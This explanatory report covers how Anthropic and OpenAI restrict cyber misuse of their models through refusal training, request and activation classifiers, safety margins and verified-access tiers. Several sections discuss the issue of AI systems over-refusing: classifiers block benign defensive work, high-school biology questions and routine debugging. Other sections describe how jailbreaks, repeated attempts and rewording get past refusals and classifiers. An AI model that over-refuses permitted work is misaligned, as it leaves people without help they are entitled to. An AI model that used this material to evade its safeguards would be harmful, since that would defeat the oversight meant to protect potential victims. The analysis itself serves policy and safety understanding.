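Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and disclosed that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning that it tried to lower them without lowering its other capabilities. The Decoder reported that the score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 53.4 per cent for the model's predecessor, Opus 4.6, to 64.3 per cent. The score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, barely changed, from 73.8 to 73.1 per cent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus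 4.7 Part 1*, also read the system card as showing cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

Opus 4.7 is about as good at reproducing vulnerabilities as the model before it. Anthropic's effort to reduce the model's cyber skill may still have been a modest success, since that skill might otherwise have risen along with coding, or it may have done very little. Only a comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without that effort could show which.

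Anthropic took a simpler approach with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, leaving cyber tasks out of their training. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* acknowledges that Opus 5 still "improved substantially" at such tasks because it had become more capable in general. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, in which models look for vulnerabilities and then try to exploit them, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model for cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 then built working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

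This is roughly the split one would expect if finding flaws depends mostly on general programming skill and exploiting them takes more specialised practice. Opus 5 set new records on general coding tests, so its gap with Mythos 5 seems to come from something specific to cyber, most likely the missing training, rather than from Mythos 5 being the better model overall.

Any loss of coding ability was again too small to see. Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, another software engineering test. But leaving out specialised lessons is a mild measure, and it barely reduced the model's skill at finding flaws. To remove that skill too, a developer would have to make the model worse at understanding code, which would surely cause a noticeable loss of coding ability.

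Even so, a model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them is a fairly good product to sell to the public, if Anthropic is right that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what needs fixing. This combination allowed the company to set looser outer checks on Opus 5 than on Fable 5 and to let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. The advantage may not last, because if general progress improved flaw-finding this much without targeted training, it could do the same for exploitation in a later model.

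### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training leaves the ability in place and changes when the model uses it. The developer writes a policy that separates allowed requests from disallowed ones, then collects examples of both. The model responds to each example, a grader scores the response against the policy, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Borderline examples do the most to determine which requests the model learns to refuse. Harmless examples matter as much as harmful ones, because a model trained only on harmful requests could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

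A model that works as an agent, running commands and using tools for hours, might decline an openly malicious request and still take a harmful step halfway through a task that began innocently. Training on written exchanges is not enough to prevent this, so since GPT-5.5 OpenAI has added simulated working environments in which the model has to act safely as well as answer safely. It builds some of them from records of real customer sessions that touched on security. OpenAI's evaluation averages scores over three sources of real chats and five of simulated agent work, so a model can't do well on conversation alone.

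Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse people who disguise what they want. The developer uses attacker models to generate prompts meant to elicit prohibited help, then trains the target model to refuse them. The target may learn to recognise only a particular attacker's style and remain vulnerable to others, so a fair test needs attacks from a source not used in training.

Developers can probably combine filtering with refusal training, at least for subjects they can filter. Filtering could in principle make refusals harder to train, since a model may need to know something about a danger to recognise it, and earlier researchers saw signs of this with toxic text. But Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did.

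### What the 91.5 per cent figure measures

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts (95 per cent confidence interval 88.4 to 94.4), compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9 to 64.1).

OpenAI tested the bare model, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in the product. A customer who got past the model's own refusal would still face those safeguards, so 8.5 per cent is not the rate at which jailbreaks work on the public service. The prompts were also unusually hard, because attacker models had written them specifically to break earlier GPT models. This partly explains those models' poor results, and the figure doesn't measure how often Astra declines ordinary requests. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which is some evidence that Astra learned to resist more than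 one attacker's methods, though a single combined figure doesn't show how it did on that half.

The interval covers only random variation in which prompts like these were sampled. Its width suggests a set of a few hundred prompts. It can't account for a person who invents a kind of attack that neither attacker model produced.

Cyber was Astra's weakest category in this test. It refused between 94.7 and 98.3 per cent of prompts about biology and violence. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the reverse pattern: cyber was its strongest category, and it refused as few as 5.8 per cent of biology prompts. One plausible reason cyber now lags is that the policy has to permit so much related work, which gives attackers more ways to make a harmful request look innocent.

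A model can also achieve a high refusal rate by turning down legitimate requests. OpenAI warns that this may explain some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that refused 87.5 per cent of the cyber prompts. OpenAI's general tests show fewer unnecessary refusals for Astra than before, but the company still expected its safeguards as a whole to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch.

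### When an attacker can try again

A refusal rate describes one attempt, but an attacker can make many. Suppose that each try succeeds 8.5 per cent of the time and that the tries are independent. The chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.915 to the power of 20, or about 0.17, so about 83 per cent of attackers would succeed at least once in 20 tries. About half would succeed within eight. At GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 41 per cent, about 80 per cent would succeed within three. On these assumptions, the improvement in Astra delays an attacker by perhaps a few minutes.

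Real attempts aren't independent, so repeated attempts may succeed less or more often than independence would imply. A model that refuses a prompt once will usually refuse it again. In the extreme case, 8.5 per cent of prompts always work and the rest never do, so resending a failed prompt is useless. But attackers read the refusal and change their approach, which raises their chances with each attempt, and anyone who finds a prompt that works can share it, so the next person needs only one attempt. The starting figure is also uncertain, since an unskilled attacker would do worse than OpenAI's attacker models and a highly skilled one might do better. A "success" here means an answer that contains unsafe help, which may fall far short of a working exploit.

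OpenAI has a second test that accounts for some of this. Its attackers converse with the model and adapt to its replies. If they get 20 attempts, for example, the model passes only if it stays safe in all 20. This is much more demanding than averaging over single prompts, and closer to what a persistent intruder would do. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

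Refusal alone is a weak defence against someone who keeps trying. The model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones unless the developer supplies it, even if the same customer has just had 19 refusals. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer because it thinks someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated help over many steps, whereas an intruder may need only one good exploit. OpenAI treats refusals as one layer among several, and for biology it trains the refusals separately from its classifiers so that the same trick is less likely to defeat both.

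### One model with two boundaries

A fixed refusal line strict enough to stop a careful intruder also stops a legitimate maintainer who sends the same words. OpenAI trained Astra with a refusal boundary that the company can move. Under the standard policy, the model helps with a fair amount of dual-use security work. Under a stricter setting, the same weights refuse most of it. OpenAI applies the stricter setting to accounts it has assessed as higher risk, using a process outside the model that looks for signs in the account's behaviour. It trained a similar switch for biology, where Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe responses under the stricter policy.

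The arrangement lets OpenAI respond with something milder than a ban. If it wrongly flags an honest penetration tester, they lose help with exploits but can still use Astra for everything else. OpenAI can therefore tighten the setting on weaker evidence than it would want before closing an account. Its *Safety overview* (2026) refers to users "flagged as potentially high risk", which is a fairly low bar.

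Switching Astra to the stricter setting doesn't remove its ability to write exploits, so a good enough jailbreak could still get it to write them. The switch also does nothing to stop a patient attacker with a new account and a clean record, who gets the standard boundary until he does something that attracts attention.

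## Classifiers that check requests and answers

Jailbreaks can get past a model's refusals, so developers also use classifiers to check requests and answers. They can retrain a classifier in a few weeks, or make it stricter in an afternoon, without changing the model.

The drawback of these classifiers is false positives. OpenAI and Anthropic have built rather similar checks, but they handle blocked requests differently, which affects how serious a false positive is.

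### A request to GPT-6 Astra

Suppose a customer with no special access gives GPT-6 Astra the source code of an image library and asks for a working exploit for any memory error in it. Astra may refuse, but if it starts to answer, the request still has to pass a two-tier system that OpenAI runs on every conversation.

OpenAI runs several fast topic classifiers that detect whether a message concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry, which OpenAI guards in the same way. They don't assess harm, so they could flag a student's question about firewalls as well as a request for an exploit. If any of them flags a message, the conversation goes to the "safety reasoner".

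The safety reasoner is a language model trained to compare an answer with a taxonomy of threats. It works out which category the answer falls into, if any, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. A reasoning model is slow and expensive to run, so it makes sense to have a faster, cheaper check first clear harmless answers, such as recipes and holiday plans.

Astra's answers reach the user a few words at a time, so a check that finishes only after the full answer has appeared is too late to withhold an exploit. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI therefore adds activation classifiers. Activations are the large arrays of intermediate numbers that a model produces as it processes text, and some patterns in them suggest that it is about to write something harmful. When a classifier detects such a pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content. The answer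 ends there if the content is harmful and otherwise resumes after a brief delay. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each one.

The customer in the example should not get the exploit, because the checks are stricter than Astra's own training. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 7.4 per cent of red-teaming tasks (simulated attacks like those companies commission on themselves) with the default safeguards, and 76.9 per cent with the looser settings for approved defenders. An ordinary customer who does this work legitimately therefore loses most of the help Astra could give. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work, and directs the people affected to its access programme.

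OpenAI tested the checks on a deliberately difficult mix of borderline requests from real traffic, conversations its investigators had selected, and synthetic examples. This is a sensible way to look for missed attacks, but a poor way to learn how often the checks interrupt ordinary customers, because most ordinary requests are not borderline.

### The same request to Claude Fable

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted customers, while Claude Fable has strict ones and is available to the public. Anthropic launched version 5 of both in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November.

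Fable's checks also run in order of how much compute they take, starting with the least. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The system combines the results from both to decide whether to block the exchange. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added variations that resembled the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks by agents because it thinks these are what would make widespread abuse possible.

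Fable's checks should block the request for an exploit too, but the customer usually gets an answer anyway. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the blocked request is still in the conversation and can trigger the checks again. Opus also has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too. Businesses that use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, their software receives a refusal with a category that identifies the classifier responsible.

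Fallback suits a developer who wants to withhold only what the new model adds. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently in its cyber capability tests, so the public model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over a model that people could already use. That conclusion holds only while the classifiers fire, and its value depends on whether it is acceptable for attackers to have Opus 4.8. Fallback also makes false positives less of a problem for honest users, who get a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. This lets Anthropic run stricter checks than customers would otherwise accept.

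The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. An attacker can't avoid them simply by moving a request into an attachment, but the blocks can confuse users. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported a block while working on a scheduler for an industrial assembly line. According to the reply, the filter checks the whole conversation and the codebase, so even a harmless message can set it off. PiunikaWeb (2026) described a similar problem in April among security researchers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Once the safeguards flagged a violation in a conversation, even a simple follow-up could fail, and the researchers had to restart the session.

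### Four classes of cyber request

A classifier needs a policy to enforce. Anthropic published its policy for Fable 5, which sorts cyber requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, debugging malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, escaping from a virtual machine | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
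| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching known flaws, responding to a break-in | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits the activities in the top row because they help attackers far more than they help defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as evading antivirus software to test it, but bans these too because they can do great harm and are often used in real attacks.

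Much high-risk dual-use work deliberately imitates an attack, so it looks malicious even when a client has paid for it. Low-risk requests usually come from defenders. Anthropic doesn't consider these requests very worrying and blocks some of them only to avoid missing high-risk ones. Benign tasks improve an organisation's security and leave almost no room for abuse, so Anthropic regards blocking them as a probable error.

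The classifiers treat some similar tasks differently. Taking malware apart to see how it works is classed as benign, but fixing a bug in it is prohibited. Both tasks require close reading of hostile code, but only the fix gives an attacker more effective malware. An email that delivers malware is also prohibited, while a scam that involves no malware is outside the scope of these classifiers.

### Finding flaws that other models miss

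Finding vulnerabilities was the hardest activity to classify, and for Fable 5 Anthropic split it between two classes. It classed a search as low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find the flaw. Otherwise, it called the search "high-uplift" and put it in the same class as exploit development.

If other tools can already find a flaw, as with Log4Shell, a model that finds it gives attackers little extra help but still gives defenders a chance to fix it.

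Under this rule, the boundary moves even if Fable stays the same. Each time another developer releases a better model, including an open-weight one, finding some flaws no longer requires Fable, so Anthropic has less reason to block searches for them. Anthropic investigated a set of vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found despite its safeguards, and reported that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could find them too.

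However, the rule is hard to apply because a classifier has to act before or during the search, when nobody knows what the model will find or whether a rival model would have found it. At best, the classifier can guess this from the difficulty of the target. The rule also lets developers raise the baseline for one another, because if each company permits whatever its competitors' models can already do, the whole industry can move to a more dangerous level without anyone having judged that level safe.

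A company can raise the baseline itself by releasing another model. Opus 5 finds flaws in source code almost as often as Mythos 5, so once everyone could search code with it, blocking the same searches on Fable protected very little.

In September Anthropic adopted a simpler rule for Fable 5.1. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which programs usually reach users. A company's own developers have its source code, so someone who has only the binary is more likely to be an outsider. Anthropic admits that some people search binaries for innocent reasons, but it blocks them too. Classifiers can apply this rule much more easily because the request shows which form of the program the user has supplied.

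The new line is also a cruder guide to danger because it does not account for how hard a flaw is to find, and intruders as well as maintainers can read an open-source library's source code. This omission may matter more with the latest model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a security firm's finding, passed on by Anthropic, that every other frontier model the firm tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model. If it is still allowed to search source code, as its predecessor was, the public can now use it to look for the sort of flaw that the earlier rule was meant to withhold.

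### The safety margin

A classifier can't identify harmful requests with certainty, so it in effect scores each request by how harmful it looks, and the developer chooses the score above which to block. A cautious developer sets this cutoff low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls that band of requests the safety margin. A request then has to look very clearly safe to get through, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

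A wide margin catches harmful requests that resemble innocent ones. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a trick that gets a request just past the boundary may produce only an answer that was harmless anyway.

The following numbers are invented, but they show why the choice is hard. Of 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 are malicious and 999,000 are legitimate.

| | Wide margin | Narrow margin |
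|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious requests caught | 99% | 90% |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 5% | 1% |
| Malicious requests stopped | 990 | 900 |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Malicious share of all blocked requests | 1.9% | 8.3% |

The wide margin stops 90 more malicious requests but blocks 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 444 for each additional malicious request stopped. That could be a good tradeoff if the 444 requests come from programmers who get a slightly weaker answer from Opus and the malicious request is for an exploit aimed at a hospital. It looks much worse if some of the 444 come from the hospital's own staff, trying to get an intruder out of their network.

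Malicious requests are so rare that nearly everyone the classifier blocks is innocent under either setting, so a single block is weak evidence against a customer. People who sent the 990 stopped requests can also reword them and try again, so stopping those requests does not mean preventing 990 attacks.

The classifier's accuracy is fixed in the table, but developers can improve it. A better classifier that caught 99 per cent of malicious requests while blocking only 1 per cent of legitimate ones would help honest users without helping attackers. A developer can also reduce blocks by narrowing the margin, which lets more attacks through, or by permitting something it used to forbid. Customers just see fewer interruptions in all three cases, so any report of fewer blocks needs evidence of which change caused them.

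### What the blocks have cost

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95 per cent of sessions in early data involved no fallback. The figure covers every topic that triggered a fallback at the time: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. It counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that it had tuned the safeguards to be stricter than ideal.

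An average over all customers also doesn't show which customers are affected most. The penetration-testing firm CovertSwarm, in *Claude Fable 5*, pointed out that most office workers would hardly notice the 5 per cent, but for anyone in security "that 5% is the job". Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had handed his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so at least some of these blocks were mistakes by the company's own definition.

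*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an unnamed outsider, tried to measure how often Fable 5's classifiers block harmless questions. The test used 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8, tested for comparison, answered all of them. Fable's classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of the 15 in virology. They blocked none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

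The test was small and covered the classifiers at only one point in time. Its clean result for computer security doesn't contradict Lee, since the questions tested textbook knowledge and Lee was doing practical work. Cyber classifiers that are triggered by hacking activity, but not by discussion of it, would produce both results.

The false positives also prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The checks refused or rerouted some of the organisations' test prompts.

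In June, Anthropic's developer account responded to complaints by saying that the company was tuning the biology and cyber classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests, according to a copy of the statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. But Anthropic reported that the next cyber classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This classifier was introduced when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a suspension caused by US export controls, and was trained to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get past the safeguards. Anthropic said that it stopped the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but gave no figure for the increase in flagged harmless requests.

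The benefit of accepting more false positives is debatable. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon research, agreed, and described what the model had done as the "find, fix, and test" loop that defenders run every day, according to the SANS Institute. The new classifier therefore blocked something both considered fairly harmless, and ordinary programmers had to deal with the extra false positives. It did help to get the model back on sale, and Anthropic says that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found both extraordinarily strong.

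With Fable 5.1 in September, Claude Code users could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company attributed part of the fall to its decision to allow vulnerability finding, which was a change of policy rather than an improvement in the classifier's accuracy.

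Separate evidence suggests that accuracy improved too. Anthropic sampled real traffic related to cybersecurity and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though still more than Opus 5. The new classifiers also seem to be as protective as the old ones, at least in the company's own tests. They flagged every example in a collection of harmful requests and resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's did. The attacker test is more informative, because a perfect score on a fixed collection may only mean that the collection has become too easy.

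Blocks fell again with Fable 5.2. Pogorelec reports that in early testing across its chat app, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both the figures and this claim come from the company, which has an obvious interest in them.

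If the two 60 per cent reductions applied to the same kind of use, cyber blocks would have fallen to about a sixth of their level on Fable 5 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). This estimate is rough because one figure covers interruptions per Claude Code session and the other covers blocks across three products. Neither figure measures how many mistaken blocks remain.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber classifiers still had a higher false-positive rate than some of its other classifiers as of September 2026, even after the improvements in Fable 5.1. The company charges customers for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It does so only for biology, attempts to copy the model and certain AI development work, because those categories had the lowest false-positive rates. Cyber requests blocked at that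 stage are free.

### Are the complaints fair?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended Anthropic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the public was never going to get Mythos. Without broad safeguards, he said, people would have had to use Opus all the time, so being sent back to it 5 per cent of the time was an improvement. He still wanted Anthropic to cut the figure to 1 per cent and then to 0.1 per cent.

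This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the public should have had the unrestricted model, but a weaker one to Lee, who wanted help with work that Anthropic never meant to block. Security teams also gained the least from the release, because for much of their work Fable was just Opus 4.8 with an extra notice.

Users objected even more strongly to safeguards they couldn't see. Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions on some work to develop frontier language models. After open-source researchers and AI safety experts criticized this, Anthropic made the restrictions visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers behind the restrictions.

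The company's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced, also applies to cyber checks. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to get right. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Openness therefore reduces precision, because every notice that helps an honest user also gives an attacker some feedback.

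For cybersecurity, the notice is surely worth that drawback. A team that asks Fable to check its code needs to know if a weaker model did the checking, or the team may trust a clean result too much. Anthropic made its cyber and biology blocks visible from the start. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, described these filters as quite sensitive and frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was being consistent and was entitled to use them.

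### How the biology classifier became more precise

The best-documented case of a classifier becoming more precise is in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which explains the failed high-school exam. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this was deliberate, because a broad classifier was ready in June and waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about biology.

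Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier on them. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research with dangerous applications.

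The update, released in August, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than students and patients. Anthropic gave only a general assurance, without a figure, about the protection that remained.

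The episode shows that a developer can remove a large share of false positives within two months by writing better rules and retraining. The same method will probably achieve less in cybersecurity, because the biology classifier started from an almost total ban and so had many easy mistakes to correct. A question about giraffes and natural selection, for example, is easy to tell from one about making a virus more infectious. More careful rules should also fix the easy errors in cybersecurity, such as blocking the assembly-line scheduler and much of the routine debugging.

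Better rules can't distinguish a penetration tester from an intruder when both send the same words. For these cases, Anthropic gives vetted customers looser settings, although its *Cyber Verification Program* warns that some of their permitted work may still be blocked.

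## Verified access for defenders

To help penetration testers without helping intruders, a developer has to find out who is asking. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both set up verified access schemes, which give looser safeguards or a stronger model to customers who pass a check of their identity and purpose. OpenAI also vetted customers in 2020, but to decide who could use its API at all. Now almost anyone can sign up, and the companies vet only people who want particular abilities, such as help with writing exploits.

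### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began with a pilot in February 2026, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions aimed at attackers had got in the way of good-faith work. Under the pilot, individuals who verified their identity would have fewer requests blocked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that verification required a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

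In April OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tier. OpenAI fine-tuned this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained it mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. Most other approved defenders used GPT-5.5 itself, with fewer of their requests blocked. The safeguards still stopped them from using it to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems.

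Many defenders still faced high refusal rates with frontier models from several companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI reorganised its offer into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the outer cyber checks from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI recommended it for most security teams. Red gave access to models with specialised cyber training, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

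The latest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, says the company trained the model to find and validate vulnerabilities while keeping to the scope that a researcher sets. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen attacks if misused.

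### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

OpenAI started by slightly loosening its checks for people who could prove their identity. Anthropic instead started by giving a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, through Project Glasswing, which launched in April. The successor, Mythos 5, followed in June, with Fable 5 as its public counterpart.

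Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, but until October it had a single level of access and covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Applicants couldn't use it to unlock activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the model was now part of its security product, Claude Security, and would soon be part of its partners' defence tools. On 6 October, it divided the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and included Mythos models in all of them. Within six months, access to Mythos had widened from a small group of organisations to include any individual bug hunter on a paid plan who could pass the checks.

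| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is exploitable | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

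Some activities stay off limits at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Any request that states a malicious purpose is also off limits, though few intruders are likely to state one.

### What an application involves

Suppose a firm of six penetration testers wants Red Team Access. An administrator of its account supplies the firm's legal name, address and registration number, completes an identity check and describes the team's work. The firm then has to show that it tests security for a living, with either a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit, in its own name, for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability.

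A small firm without such proof must meet more requirements. It must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. OpenAI asked for a LinkedIn profile on its early review form, so the standard of proof has risen.

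The firm must also attest to security measures, including background checks on staff, devices that the firm controls, and a login method that a fake website can't capture. An attestation is only the firm's word, but a false one gives Anthropic a clear reason to remove the firm.

Even with access, the firm may use the model only on its own code and systems and for independent bug hunting. Its business is testing other companies' systems, which requires separate approval for each service it sells. The usual arrangement is a managed service, in which only the firm's staff prompt the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This restriction is sensible because Anthropic has vetted the testers but not their clients.

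Individuals who apply for Defense Access have much less to do. They show a physical identity document, describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie.

OpenAI's process for companies is similar. The applicant fills in a form and Persona verifies the business, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI then decides whether the applicant is eligible and suitable. After approval, the safeguards loosen only once an administrator turns Daybreak on for chosen users or projects. People who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, through ChatGPT must also switch Daybreak on before making a request, so an approved engineer doing ordinary programming keeps the ordinary safeguards.

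Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires additional approval, and by default API customers can reach it only from agreed network addresses. OpenAI forbids customers to pass Daybreak access on to their own customers unless they are security vendors that have joined its partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described the programme when it began in June.

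Both companies require approved users to protect their accounts against hijacking. Individual Daybreak members have needed a physical security key since 1 September. They must also turn on OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, a set of protections against account takeover. Anthropic's approved organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account, so anyone who copies it gets the same access as the owner. From 15 December, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

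Approved customers also give up some privacy. Some businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer keeps no record of their prompts and answers. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit these agreements for its more permissive models, especially when customers use them through another company's platform and OpenAI can't see who is asking or why. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to let it retain data, except organisations that already have an exemption. By default, it also requires customers to let its staff review automated warnings. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support such reviews, so most Bedrock customers can't join.

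### How much approval unlocks

OpenAI has measured how many tasks its models complete at different levels of access. The last column comes from a separate test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a system. A dash means OpenAI gave no figure.

| Model and access | Proof-of-concept exploits | Red-teaming tasks | Advanced requests |
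|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 5% | 8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2.4% | 7.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 92% | 76.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | – | – | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | – | – | 95.0% |

With Daybreak Blue, both general-purpose models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Astra does much better at writing exploits with Blue because Blue removes safeguards that otherwise block a skill the model already has.

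OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced the test behind the 3.5 per cent figure, shows that the test concentrates on the most dangerous dual-use work. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Astra refuses nearly all security work for approved customers, although OpenAI's description of the requests as "arbitrary" gives that impression. Blue removes the outer checks but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, and those refusals account for most of what remains blocked. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and it completed 95 per cent of the same kind of request.

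This gives OpenAI two barriers that it can lower separately. A thief who took over a Blue account would get little help with the advanced requests but would still get working demonstrations of individual flaws. One of those may be enough against a poorly defended target.

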